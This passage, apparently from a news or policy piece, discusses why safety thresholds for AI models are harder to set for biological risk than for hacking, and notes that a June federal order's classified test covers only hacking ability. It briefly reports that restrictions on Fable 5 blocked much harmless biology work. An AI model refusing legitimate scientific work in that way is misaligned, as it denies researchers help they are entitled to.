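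The rule is harder to apply to biology because the evidence about severity is weaker. Researchers can run an exploit on a test computer to see whether it works, but they can't ask novices to make a pandemic virus. They have to use safer tests, such as asking a novice to write a feasible laboratory protocol, and someone who can write one may still fail to carry it out. A developer that waits for firm proof could release a model capable of catastrophic harm, while one that restricts every plausible danger will block a lot of harmless biology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

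The classified test in the June order measures only hacking ability. A specialised biology model could therefore fall outside the federal review even if it posed a greater risk than any model the review covers. Officials did consider GPT-5.6 Sol's biological abilities, but Sol was also OpenAI's strongest hacking model.
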